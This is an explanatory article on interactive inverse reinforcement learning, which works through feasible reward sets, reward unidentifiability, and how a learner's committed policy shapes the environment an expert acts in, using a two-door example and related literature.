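# Interactive inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a shared reward by shaping the environment an expert acts in

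## What can be learned from watching an expert in one fixed environment?

In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning problem, two agents act in the same environment and pursue the same goal, but only the expert, often a human, knows what the goal is. The other agent, the learner, has to infer the goal from the expert's behaviour and help in the meantime. In each round the learner commits to a way of acting, and the expert responds to it. The learner's behaviour affects what the expert's actions lead to, so the learner influences which demonstrations it sees. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) gives the example of a maze in which a human walks towards a target and the learner unlocks doors without knowing where the target is.

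Interactive inverse reinforcement learning grew out of classical inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to find the reward that an agent is maximising, given its behaviour and a description of its surroundings. Russell (1998) posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) worked out its basic mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes the learner in this classical setting as a passive observer that cannot influence the expert.

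A learner can infer a lot about an expert's reward just by watching. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But some questions about an expert's reward stay open however long the learner watches, and these are the reason to consider interaction.

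### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, such as a square in a maze, and picks an action $a$. The dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that this action leads to each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s)$ gives the numerical reward the agent collects in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The environment consists of all of this except the reward function.

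A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The Q-value is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ only afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share the same Q-values, written $Q^*$ (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

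Suppose an expert is in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room B. The right door leads to room A with probability $p$ and otherwise to room C. The reward is 1 in room A, 0.7 in room B and 0 in room C. The expert collects the reward once, without discounting, when it enters a room, and the episode ends. The left door therefore has a Q-value of 0.7 and the right door has a Q-value of $p$. For now $p$ is 0.5, so the left door is better.

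### How an expert turns rewards into behaviour

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner has to assume something about how the reward produced that behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the expert is optimal, in which case it goes left every time.

People are not that consistent, and the usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann-rational expert, which chooses better actions exponentially more often:

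$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the expert is. At $\beta = 0$ it picks doors at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal expert. Its choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ times the gap between the Q-values, and that gap is 0.2 here. An expert with $\beta = 5$ goes left about 73% of the time, one with $\beta = 10$ about 88%, and one with $\beta = 50$ almost always. Kleine Büning and colleagues use both models and note that the Boltzmann form is also common in economics and cognitive science.

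Rawat and Rust explain that economists who estimate preferences from choices over time usually interpret the randomness differently. They assume that the person chooses optimally but knows things the observer does not. An occasional trip through the right door would then have a good reason that the observer can't see. Under standard assumptions about these hidden reasons, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form, so using the formula does not require assuming that the expert makes mistakes.

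The optimal expert is the easier of the two to analyse, and Ng and Russell proved their main result for this case.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Suppose the learner knows the dynamics and sees the expert's whole policy. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that would make that policy optimal. Ng and Russell found an exact test for whether a reward function belongs to this set.

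The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, walks through in lecture slides, begins from the definition of optimality: in no state does another action have a higher Q-value than the expert's own. Write out both Q-values with the formula above. The reward $R(s)$ stands on both sides, since the expert collects it whatever it does next, and it cancels. What is left is a comparison of futures. The state that the expert's action leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the state that the alternative leads to. Written for all states at once, the condition is

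$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. $R$ is a column of numbers, one reward per state. $P_\pi$ is a table whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state when the expert follows its policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, which gives the expected number of visits to each state from each starting state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visit counts by the rewards gives $V^\pi$, the value of every state under the expert's policy.

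The factor $(P_\pi - P_a)$ then compares where the expert's usual action leads with where action $a$ would lead. The product has one entry per state, which, multiplied by $\gamma$, is what the expert would lose by taking $a$ once in that state and then returning to its usual policy. A reward is feasible exactly when none of these losses is negative, meaning that no such deviation would increase the expert's expected return.

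The learner knows everything in the condition except $R$, which is only multiplied by known numbers, so each inequality cuts the space of possible rewards along a plane. If the rewards have upper and lower limits, the feasible set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes. The learner can compute those faces directly from the environment and the policy.

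In the two-door example the hall is the only place with a choice, and the value of each room is just its reward. The whole condition shrinks to a single inequality:

$$R(B) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 R(A) + \tfrac12 R(C).$$

At $p = 0.5$, an optimal expert's behaviour can show only that room B is worth at least the average of A and C. The true rewards satisfy this inequality, but so do many others with quite different meanings. Here are four sets of rewards under which the expert goes left at $p = 0.5$, with the door the expert would favour under each if $p$ were 0.9.

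| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best door at p = 0.5 | Best door at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 (the true rewards) | left | right |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | left | left |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | left | left |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | left | left |

In the third row, where $p = 0.5$, rooms A and C are interchangeable in the inequality, so the learner cannot even tell which the expert prefers.

Watching the expert repeat the same choice adds no information. If any reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each room at the outset, the inequality rules out exactly half of the possibilities, and the expert's first trip through the left door is enough to establish it.

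### Two sources of ambiguity

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh distinguish representational unidentifiability, which arises because different numbers can represent the same preferences, from experimental unidentifiability, which arises from observing too little.

On the representational side, if every room in the example gains 5 points, the left door is worth 5.7 and the right door 5.5, so the expert still goes left. Multiplying the original rewards by 10 makes the values 7 and 5, which also leaves the choice unchanged. Amin and Singh prove that for any positive number $\alpha$ and any constant $c$, the rewards $R$ and $\alpha R + c$ have the same optimal policies in every environment built on the same states, so no behaviour of an optimal expert could distinguish them. They compare the choice of scale to choosing between dollars and cents.

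Adding a constant to every reward leaves the expert's best behavior unchanged only if the expert collects rewards for the same length of time whatever it does. Amin and Singh guarantee this by letting the process run forever, and in the two-door example every route ends after one room. If the expert could end the game early, an extra point per step would give it a reason to keep playing.

By convention, we remove differences in scale and shift by subtracting the lowest reward from every reward and dividing by the range, so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh show that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when this procedure turns them into the same list. The rewards in the two-door example already have this form, so a learner there could at most find the order of the rooms and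 the number 0.7.

A constant reward remains feasible after every observation, however many environments the expert is watched in. An expert that values every state equally has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh's definition of identification therefore requires an algorithm to recover the true reward, up to scale and shift, only when that reward is not constant. When it is constant, the algorithm may give any answer. This seems fair, because an indifferent expert may happen to behave just like one with preferences, and any method that always recognised indifference would also misjudge some experts who do have preferences. In practice, people who use these methods already believe that the expert wants something.

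Experimental ambiguity is the ambiguity that remains after setting aside scale, shift and the constant reward. The four rows of the table differ in this sense, because they lead to different behaviour in some environments. Amin and Singh give a larger example. An agent in a walled grid takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. Perhaps only $x$ has a reward, or perhaps another square $y$ has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to $x$ goes that way. The agent's policy in that one grid is consistent with both possibilities, but a different arrangement of walls would distinguish them.

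### Choosing one reward anyway

A learner that can watch the expert in only one environment usually still has to act on some reward, and most of the classical literature is about which feasible reward to pick. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method maximizes the gap in Q-value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states, with a penalty on large rewards to favor simple solutions.

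In the two-door example, with rewards between 0 and 1, this rule gives B a reward of 1 and both A and C a reward of 0, as shown in the last row of the table. These rewards explain the expert's choice of the left door as strongly as possible, but they give the lowest possible reward to room A, which is actually the best room in the building.

Amin and Singh tested the rule on a larger problem, a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They generated 100 random mazes, tried a range of penalties in each, and kept the best combination of maze and penalty. The resulting estimate was still off by more than 5 on the worst square, a larger error than they would have got by guessing 5 for every square.

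Other approaches use probability distributions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), compute a distribution over rewards by combining prior knowledge with the evidence from the expert's actions. If the two-door learner starts with equal odds on all rewards between 0 and 1 and sees an optimal expert go left, its average estimate is about 0.71 for B and 0.42 for each of A and C. The estimate for B is close to the truth by luck. Those for A and C must be equal because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two rooms. Ziebart and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), had noisy driving data in mind. They assign probabilities to the expert's routes and choose the least committal distribution that matches the observed behaviour.

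One could also copy the expert without trying to recover the reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy that encounters the features relevant to the reward, such as fast roads or stop signs, about as often as the expert does. If the match is close, the policy gets nearly as much reward as the expert, even if the learner has the reward wrong. This guarantee only covers a learner doing the expert's task under the expert's dynamics. Kleine Büning and colleagues stress that two cooperating agents may need to do entirely different things. For example, an agent that has to unlock doors for a person can't do so just by imitating how the person walks through them.

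*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the same difficulty for a learner that must act in a new environment with no further data. In its classification, some methods choose any feasible reward and treat it as the right one, which often fails in practice. Others guard against the worst feasible reward, which can be overcautious and is generally hard to compute. In the two-door example with $p$ changed to 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a learner minimizing its worst-case loss from a single choice of door would still go left, because it could lose at most 0.4 by going left but as much as 1 by going right.

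Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the rewards that fit the expert. They first show that giving equal weight to every reward in a cube favors some policies, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the cube than others. They then build a set of rewards in which every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share, and compute the centroid, or average point, of the part that fits the expert. For an optimal expert, in every state the expert visited, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the action it took and 0 to every other action.

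A learner can find this centroid from little data. If the expert's route covers 20 states and each state appears in at least a tenth of the recorded trajectories, about 60 trajectories are enough to find it exactly with 95% confidence. Planning with the centroid in the original environment always gives an optimal policy for the true reward.

Planning with the centroid in a new environment mostly leads to replaying the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a grid where the expert moved right for a few squares and stopped. They then reversed the controls, so that the "right" action moved the agent left, and planned with the centroid. The resulting policy was close to one designed to mimic the expert's actions. This was correct if the expert cared about pressing "right", but not if it wanted to reach a certain square, which would now require pressing "left". The demonstrations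 were consistent with both goals, so using the centroid is a sensible way to act without knowing which one the expert had.

In the two-door example, the centroid gives the left door a value of 1 and the right door a value of 0 at every $p$, but the real expert would switch to the right door as soon as $p$ rose above 0.7. Any other rule that treats A and C alike, as the evidence at $p = 0.5$ does, also gives the right door the same value at every $p$, so it never predicts the switch. To find out that room A is the one worth reaching, the learner has to see what the expert does at another value of $p$.

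## How does the learner's policy become the expert's environment?

In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, the learner acts in the same environment as the expert and can change the transition probabilities $p$, which determine where the expert's actions lead. Kleine Büning and colleagues model this as a two-agent Markov decision process. Their construction relies on the fact that once the learner fixes its policy, the expert faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose dynamics the learner has chosen.

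### Two agents, one reward

At each step, the learner and the expert simultaneously choose actions $a$ and $b$. The joint dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and both actions. Both agents receive the same reward $R(s)$, which depends only on the state.

Both agents also know the joint dynamics, but only the expert knows $R$. The learner doesn't see the rewards, so it cannot use trial and error to tell whether an episode went well. All its evidence about the reward comes from what the expert does.

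An episode goes as follows:

1. The learner commits to a policy $\pi^1$.
2. The expert sees this commitment and responds with a policy $\pi^2$.
3. Both agents follow their policies until the episode ends, and the learner observes the response.

Kleine Büning and colleagues consider two versions of the last step. With full information, the learner sees the whole policy $\pi^2$, including what the expert would have done in states it never reached. This is realistic if episodes are long, or if the learner repeats the same commitment often enough to see how the expert behaves everywhere. With partial information, the learner sees one trajectory, the sequence of states and both agents' actions.

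In the two-door example, the full-information and trajectory versions tell the learner the same thing about an optimal expert, because there is only one choice to observe. They differ for a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 10$. At $p = 0.5$, full information would give the learner the expert's choice probabilities, 88% left and 12% right. A trajectory would show only one trip through one door, and about one time in eight that would be the door the expert considers worse.

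This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower sees the commitment and responds. In the usual examples the two have different interests, as when one firm sets its output before a competitor does. Here the learner leads, the expert follows, and their interests are identical. The order still matters because the expert doesn't have to guess what the learner will do, and the learner knows exactly what the expert was responding to. If the expert had to work out the learner's policy by watching its actions, each response would also depend on what the expert believed at the time. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave that version to future work.

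*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same order of play, with a leader that chooses its actions over repeated rounds to learn the follower's unknown cost function.

### Averaging over the learner's actions

Take an expert in state $s$ that is considering action $b$. It doesn't know which action the learner is about to take, but it has seen the commitment, so it knows the probability $\pi^1(a \mid s)$ of each one. To get the chance of ending up in $s'$, it weights the joint dynamics by these probabilities and adds them up:

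$$P_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi^1(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The left-hand side no longer contains the learner's action. It gives the probabilities of the next states from the current state and the expert's action alone, so it defines the dynamics of a single-agent problem, called the induced environment. The expert can therefore plan as if it were alone. The policy the learner commits to changes only the dynamics $P_{\pi^1}$, and the expert's states, actions, reward and discount factor stay the same.

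The derivation requires the learner's policy to depend only on the current state. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, point out that if one agent follows a fixed policy that also depends on the history, the other agent no longer faces a Markov decision process on the original states. For example, if the learner unlocked a door only at the expert's second attempt, the current square in the maze would not be enough to predict what happens next, so the expert would have to keep track of its attempts.

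The expert's response is also easier to interpret because the reward depends only on the state. If unlocking a door carried a penalty that both agents shared, a new commitment by the learner would change both the expected reward and the consequences of the expert's actions, and the learner would have to separate the two effects when interpreting the response.

The formula changes slightly when the expert sees the learner's action before choosing its own. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, with the learner as leader and the expert as follower. It treats the leader's current action as part of the follower's state, so the induced dynamics have to predict the leader's next action along with the next state.

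### Setting p in the two-door example

To make the learner responsible for $p$, put it in charge of a switch behind the right door. The switch has two positions. In one of them the right door leads to room A, and in the other it leads to room C. The left door leads to room B in either case. The expert can't see the switch when it chooses a door, but it knows that the learner will set it to A with probability $p$. The formula then gives

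$$P_{\pi^1}(A \mid \text{hall}, \text{right}) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p.$$

By randomising between two positions, the learner can set any value of $p$ from 0 to 1.

The left door is still worth 0.7 and the right door $p$, so an optimal expert goes left if the learner commits to a policy with $p$ below 0.7 and right if $p$ is above 0.7. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 10$ shifts gradually, going right 12% of the time at $p = 0.5$, 50% at $p = 0.7$ and 88% at $p = 0.9$. The rewards of the three rooms are the same throughout.

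A real learner will often have less control. Suppose the switch is faulty, so that the right door leads to room A 80% of the time in the first position and 30% of the time in the second. By randomising between the positions, the learner can now only set $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8, which is still enough to make the expert change doors. If the range were only 0.3 to 0.6, the expert would go left whatever the learner did.

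Dimitrakakis and colleagues introduced a measure of this power called influence. It is the largest change in the next-state probabilities that an agent can cause by switching actions, adding up the absolute changes over all next states. The perfect switch gives the learner an influence of 2, the highest possible value, and the first faulty switch gives it 1. Kleine Büning and colleagues note that if the learner has no influence, all its commitments induce the same environment, so the problem becomes classical inverse reinforcement learning. They add that if the expert has no influence, its actions don't affect what happens, so they carry no information about the reward.

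Some methods avoid this limit by letting the learner set the dynamics directly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner selects the dynamics from a given set in each round and watches the expert act under them. In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has to produce the dynamics through its own behaviour while also trying to be useful.

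### Reading a response in its context

The expert adapts to each policy $\pi^1$ the learner commits to, so the learner can interpret the expert's response $\pi^2$ only together with $\pi^1$. Kleine Büning and colleagues call such demonstrations context-dependent. The learner treats each pair $(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ as a demonstration of $\pi^2$ in the environment with dynamics $P_{\pi^1}$.

In the two-door example, a trip through the left door means that

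$$R(B) \;\ge\; p\,R(A) + (1-p)\,R(C),$$

and a trip through the right door means the reverse. The same action therefore supports a different conclusion at each $p$. Going left at $p = 0.1$ mostly shows that room B is at least about as good as room C, and going left at $p = 0.9$ would mostly show that it is at least about as good as room A. Two different actions, on the other hand, can come from one unchanged reward. The real expert goes left at $p = 0.5$ and right at $p = 0.9$. A learner that took both trips for demonstrations in the same fixed environment would have to conclude that the expert was indifferent, inconsistent or had changed its mind. Read in context, the trip to the right rules out the three false sets of rewards that also explained the trip to the left at $p = 0.5$, since under each of them the expert would have gone left again.

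The mathematics of the feasible reward set does not have to change in this setting. Kleine Büning and colleagues apply Ng and Russell's test to each of the expert's responses, replacing the fixed dynamics with those the learner's policy induces.

Even a learner that reads each response correctly will get different estimates from different environments. Kleine Büning and colleagues illustrate this with three mazes that have the same reward in the top right corner. They let a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 10$ navigate each maze, gave the learner the expert's full policy, and computed the average reward estimate with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The three estimates differed, each partly reflecting the layout of its maze.

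### What the learner is trying to achieve

The learner wants the two agents to collect as much reward as possible, so the natural yardstick is the best commitment it could have made. Write $\pi^2(\pi^1)$ for the expert's response to $\pi^1$, and $V_{\pi^1, \pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)$ for the expected discounted reward when the episode starts in $s_0$ and the agents follow these two policies. The value of the best commitment is

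$$V^* = \max_{\pi^1}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_{\pi^1, \pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)\big],$$

where the expectation averages over possible starting states. The per-episode regret of a commitment is how far it falls short of this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi^1) = V^* - \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_{\pi^1, \pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)\big].$$

In the two-door example the best commitment is $p = 1$. The right door then always leads to room A, an optimal expert takes it, and both agents collect 1.

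| Commitment | Optimal expert's choice | Expected reward | Per-episode regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| p = 0.6 | left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| p = 0.8 | right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| p = 1 | right | 1 | 0 |

Regret compares the learner with the best it could do alongside this expert. An expert with $\beta = 10$ would still take the left door about 5% of the time at $p = 1$, which lowers the expected reward to 0.986. Since no commitment does better with this expert, $V^*$ is 0.986 and the learner has no regret at $p = 1$ despite the expert's mistakes.

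Total regret is the sum of the regrets from each episode. With an optimal expert, a learner that commits to $p = 0.5$, then 0.9 and then 1 has a total regret of $0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4$, while one that stays at 0.5 adds another 0.3 in every episode. A commitment made purely to test the expert also counts towards this total. The learner can't compute the total because it doesn't know the reward, so regret is a measure for the people who design and evaluate the learner.

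The differences from the classical problem are these:

| | Classical inverse reinforcement learning | Interactive inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the dynamics? | Nobody; the expert acts in one fixed environment | The learner, through its commitments |
| How do the data arrive? | Usually as one batch of demonstrations | Online, with one response per episode |
| Does the learner act too? | Not during the demonstrations | Yes, alongside the expert in every episode |
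| What counts as success? | A reward that explains the behaviour, or a good policy planned with it | Low regret over the commitments actually made |

### Why copying the expert would not help

Apprenticeship learning doesn't help a learner whose job differs from the expert's. In the maze experiments of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the learner chooses which two of four doors to unlock, and the expert chooses a direction in which to move a cart. The learner has six possible actions, none of which corresponds to any of the expert's four.

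Trying to preserve the expert's behaviour would also be a mistake. At $p = 0.5$ the expert goes left, which is the right response to a poor commitment by the learner. A learner that tried to support the trip to room B would keep $p$ low, and the two would collect 0.7 in every episode. To collect 1, the learner has to create a situation in which the expert acts in a way the learner has never observed. It can only plan for that if it knows something about the reward of room A, so it needs to infer rewards and not just predict actions.

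The learner also has to get this information without the expert's help. The expert does what is best, or nearly best, in the environment it faces, so an episode is informative only because of the policy the learner committed to. Kleine Büning and colleagues contrast this setting with the cross-training method of Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in which a human and a robot repeatedly swap roles and the human steers what the robot learns, and with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human can choose demonstrations for their teaching value.

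### Earlier work on changing an agent's incentives

The idea of learning someone's reward by changing their surroundings is older than interactive inverse reinforcement learning. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) considered an interested party, such as a teacher, who wants an agent, such as a student, to behave differently. The teacher can't force the student but can offer gold stars. How many stars it takes depends on what the student already cares about, which the teacher doesn't know. Zhang and Parkes objected to asking the student directly, because questions are intrusive and people may find them hard to answer. They also observed that existing inverse reinforcement learning methods did not generate new evidence.

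Their alternative was to learn from the agent's responses to incentives. In a companion paper, Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, set out the method for a teacher with a specific target policy in mind. The teacher adds a payment $\Delta(s) \ge 0$ to some of the states, within a budget, and the agent then plans with the reward $R + \Delta$. Each round has three steps:

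1. The teacher guesses a reward that fits everything the agent has done so far.
2. It offers payments that would produce the target policy if the guess were correct.
3. It watches what the agent does. If the agent follows the target policy, the teacher stops. Otherwise the guess was wrong, and Ng and Russell's inequalities, applied to $R + \Delta$, rule out that guess and many other rewards.

If the teacher always guesses the centroid of the remaining rewards, every failed round removes at least $1/e$ of their volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds therefore grows only logarithmically with the required precision, and linearly with the number of states. Computing the exact centroid is too slow in practice, so Zhang and Parkes also proposed a faster rule. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, that rule needed about 10 rounds on average.

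The teacher can stop without finding the true reward, because the reward is only a means to the target policy. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended this version to teachers who see only part of the agent's behaviour or care about only part of its policy.

Paying the expert and changing the dynamics reveal different things about the reward. If the switch in the two-door example is stuck at $p = 0.5$ and the learner pays the expert $x$ for entering room A, the right door is worth $0.5(1 + x)$, and the expert switches to it once $x$ exceeds 0.4. The learner could then infer that room B is worth 0.2 more than the average of A and C, in the same units as the payment. This would tell it something about the scale of the reward, which no change in the dynamics can reveal when the expert is optimal. But no payments for entering the three rooms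 could show whether the expert prefers A or C, because at $p = 0.5$ only the sum of their rewards affects its choice. The learner would have to change $p$ to find that out.

Zhang and Parkes needed to know the scale of the agent's rewards, because a teacher who knows only their relative sizes can't tell how much to offer. A five-dollar discount, for example, won't persuade someone to buy a car. A cooperative learner needs the scale less, since the best policy to commit to when the expert is optimal is the same at any scale.

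At the end of their second 2008 paper, Zhang and Parkes suggested changing the available actions or the dynamics instead of the reward, and noted that their method would need little modification. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, then put these options into one framework that covers any agent whose decisions depend on its surroundings and on some unknown parameters. Its examples include rearranging a website's user interface and placing obstacles in a robot's way.

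Kleine Büning and colleagues describe their learner as a designer of environments in this tradition. The teacher has its own goals and tries to steer the agent towards them, but the learner has no goal apart from the expert's and influences the expert in order to learn from it and help it. Zhang and Parkes assumed that the agent responds to the current payments without considering how its response might affect later ones, so a student would not slack off to be offered more gold stars. The expert in interactive inverse reinforcement learning likewise responds only to the current commitment.

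### The helper-AI problem

The other half of the construction, in which one agent influences another through its own actions, comes from 2017 work by Dimitrakakis and colleagues. Dimitrakakis later co-authored the paper on interactive inverse reinforcement learning. The 2017 work studied two agents who both know their shared reward but disagree about the dynamics. Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose human driver can take over. The human overestimates the danger of rare events and so sometimes intervenes when it would be better not to. The AI, which has the correct model of the road, commits to a way of driving, and the human responds with what would be best if the human's own model were right.

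If the AI ignores the disagreement and drives as though the human had the correct model, the loss compared with the best joint policy is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $d$ is the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, measured in the same way as influence, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound is 2 out of a maximum total reward of 10, so a small disagreement can cause a large loss, at least in the worst case. An AI that knows the human's model can choose a commitment that takes the human's errors into account, which greatly increased reward in experiments on a simulated driving problem and a small foraging game.

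Interactive inverse reinforcement learning keeps the shared reward and the commitment from this problem, but the two agents now agree on the dynamics and the AI has to infer the reward.

More recent work also drops the assumption that the reward is shared. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* includes the example of a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, who both want to avoid a collision but are going to different places. The car knows its own reward and has to infer the pedestrian's. The leader in Kusaka and colleagues' work is in a similar position. Each time the leader updates its policy, the follower faces new dynamics, and the leader estimates the follower's reward from how the follower responds. In such cases, the learner's policy still shapes the expert's environment in the same way, but the learner needs the expert's reward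 only to predict how the expert will respond, not to decide what to aim for.

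## When do an optimal expert's responses pin down the reward?

A learner can combine what it infers from the expert's responses in different environments. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that after $t$ episodes a reward is feasible exactly when it satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities for every commitment and response so far. The feasible reward set is therefore an intersection:

$$\mathcal{R}_t = \mathcal{R}(\pi^1_1,\pi^2_1)\,\cap\,\dots\,\cap\,\mathcal{R}(\pi^1_t,\pi^2_t).$$

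Another episode can remove rewards from this set but can't add any, and if the expert is optimal, the true reward stays in it. In the maze from the paper's experiments, which has 392 states and four expert actions, each response adds at most 1,176 inequalities, though many of them follow from what the learner already knows.

In a fixed environment, a new demonstration helps mainly when it covers new state-action pairs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study several imperfect demonstrators and assume a known limit on how much reward each one gives up. They prove that another demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible set if it spends enough of its time on pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. How much time is enough depends on the limit. For example, if earlier demonstrations covered 20 pairs and the new demonstrator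 spends 10% of its time on others, the limit must be below 0.005 for this guarantee to hold, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. If the learner can change the environment, even a familiar action can be informative.

### Closing in on room B

Suppose the expert in the two-door example is optimal and the learner can set $p$ to any value. The learner starts at $p = 0.5$, then raises $p$ after each trip to the left and lowers it after each trip to the right, halving the step each time. The learner initially knows only that each room's reward is between 0 and 1, and the last column shows how much of that original range of possibilities is still feasible.

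| p | Expert's choice | What the learner knows, with C at 0 and A at 1 | Share still feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | left | only that B is worth at least the average of A and C | 50% |
| 0.75 | right | B is between 0.5 and 0.75 | 4.2% |
| 0.625 | left | B is between 0.625 and 0.75 | 2.1% |
| 0.6875 | left | B is between 0.6875 and 0.75 | 1.0% |

The learner learns most from the expert's trip to the right. Raising the chance of room A made the right door more attractive, so A must be worth more than C. B's value lies between one half and three quarters of the way from C's value to A's, so the learner now knows the order of all three rooms. Each later episode halves the interval for B, and ten episodes in total would narrow it to about 0.001.

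The learner could have stopped after two episodes and still cooperated optimally. Those episodes had established that A was the best room, so $p = 1$ was the best commitment whatever the exact value of B. The other two episodes added 0.6 to the learner's regret without changing what it should do. Kleine Büning and colleagues point out more generally that different rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour, so a learner may be able to cooperate perfectly without identifying the reward.

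### Searching with any dynamics

The bisection works because the right door is a gamble between the best and the worst room. Amin and Singh use the same kind of gamble to identify rewards over any number of states. They assume the learner can choose any dynamics and sees the expert's whole policy each time.

The learner first finds the best and worst states through knockout tournaments. It pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the expert where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. If the expert stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the partner. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. With 100 states, the learner needs seven rounds to find the best state and another seven to find the worst.

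The learner then makes it impossible to leave either of these two states. In every other state, the expert can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $q$ and to the worst one otherwise. If it stays, the state is worth at least $q$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and if it gambles, the state is worth at most $q$. The learner can set a different $q$ for each state and bisect the ranges of possible rewards for all of them at once, so seven more rounds locate the other 98 rewards to within 0.01.

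For $d$ states and a precision of $\varepsilon$, the whole procedure takes $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ environments. Doubling the number of states adds only two rounds, one to each tournament. This speed depends on seeing the expert's choice in every state. A single trajectory in one of these tournaments would never leave the pair of states it started in. (For an expert that randomises in a known way, two environments are typically enough, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).)

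### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to have this much control, so they also study one that must choose from a given set of environments, such as the mazes it can build by putting up walls in a grid. This learner may never identify the reward, because even trying every environment in the set may not be enough. Its aim is therefore to rule out as many rewards as possible in a small number of experiments.

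Their method is greedy. For each available environment, the learner finds which of the expert's possible remaining responses would rule out the smallest volume of rewards. It then picks the environment where that volume is largest. Looking only one step ahead loses little, because running an experiment later never rules out more rewards than running it earlier would have. Suppose the best possible strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume in $n$ experiments. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume after $n \ln(V/\varepsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ is the initial volume of possible rewards. To come within 1% of $V$, it needs at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

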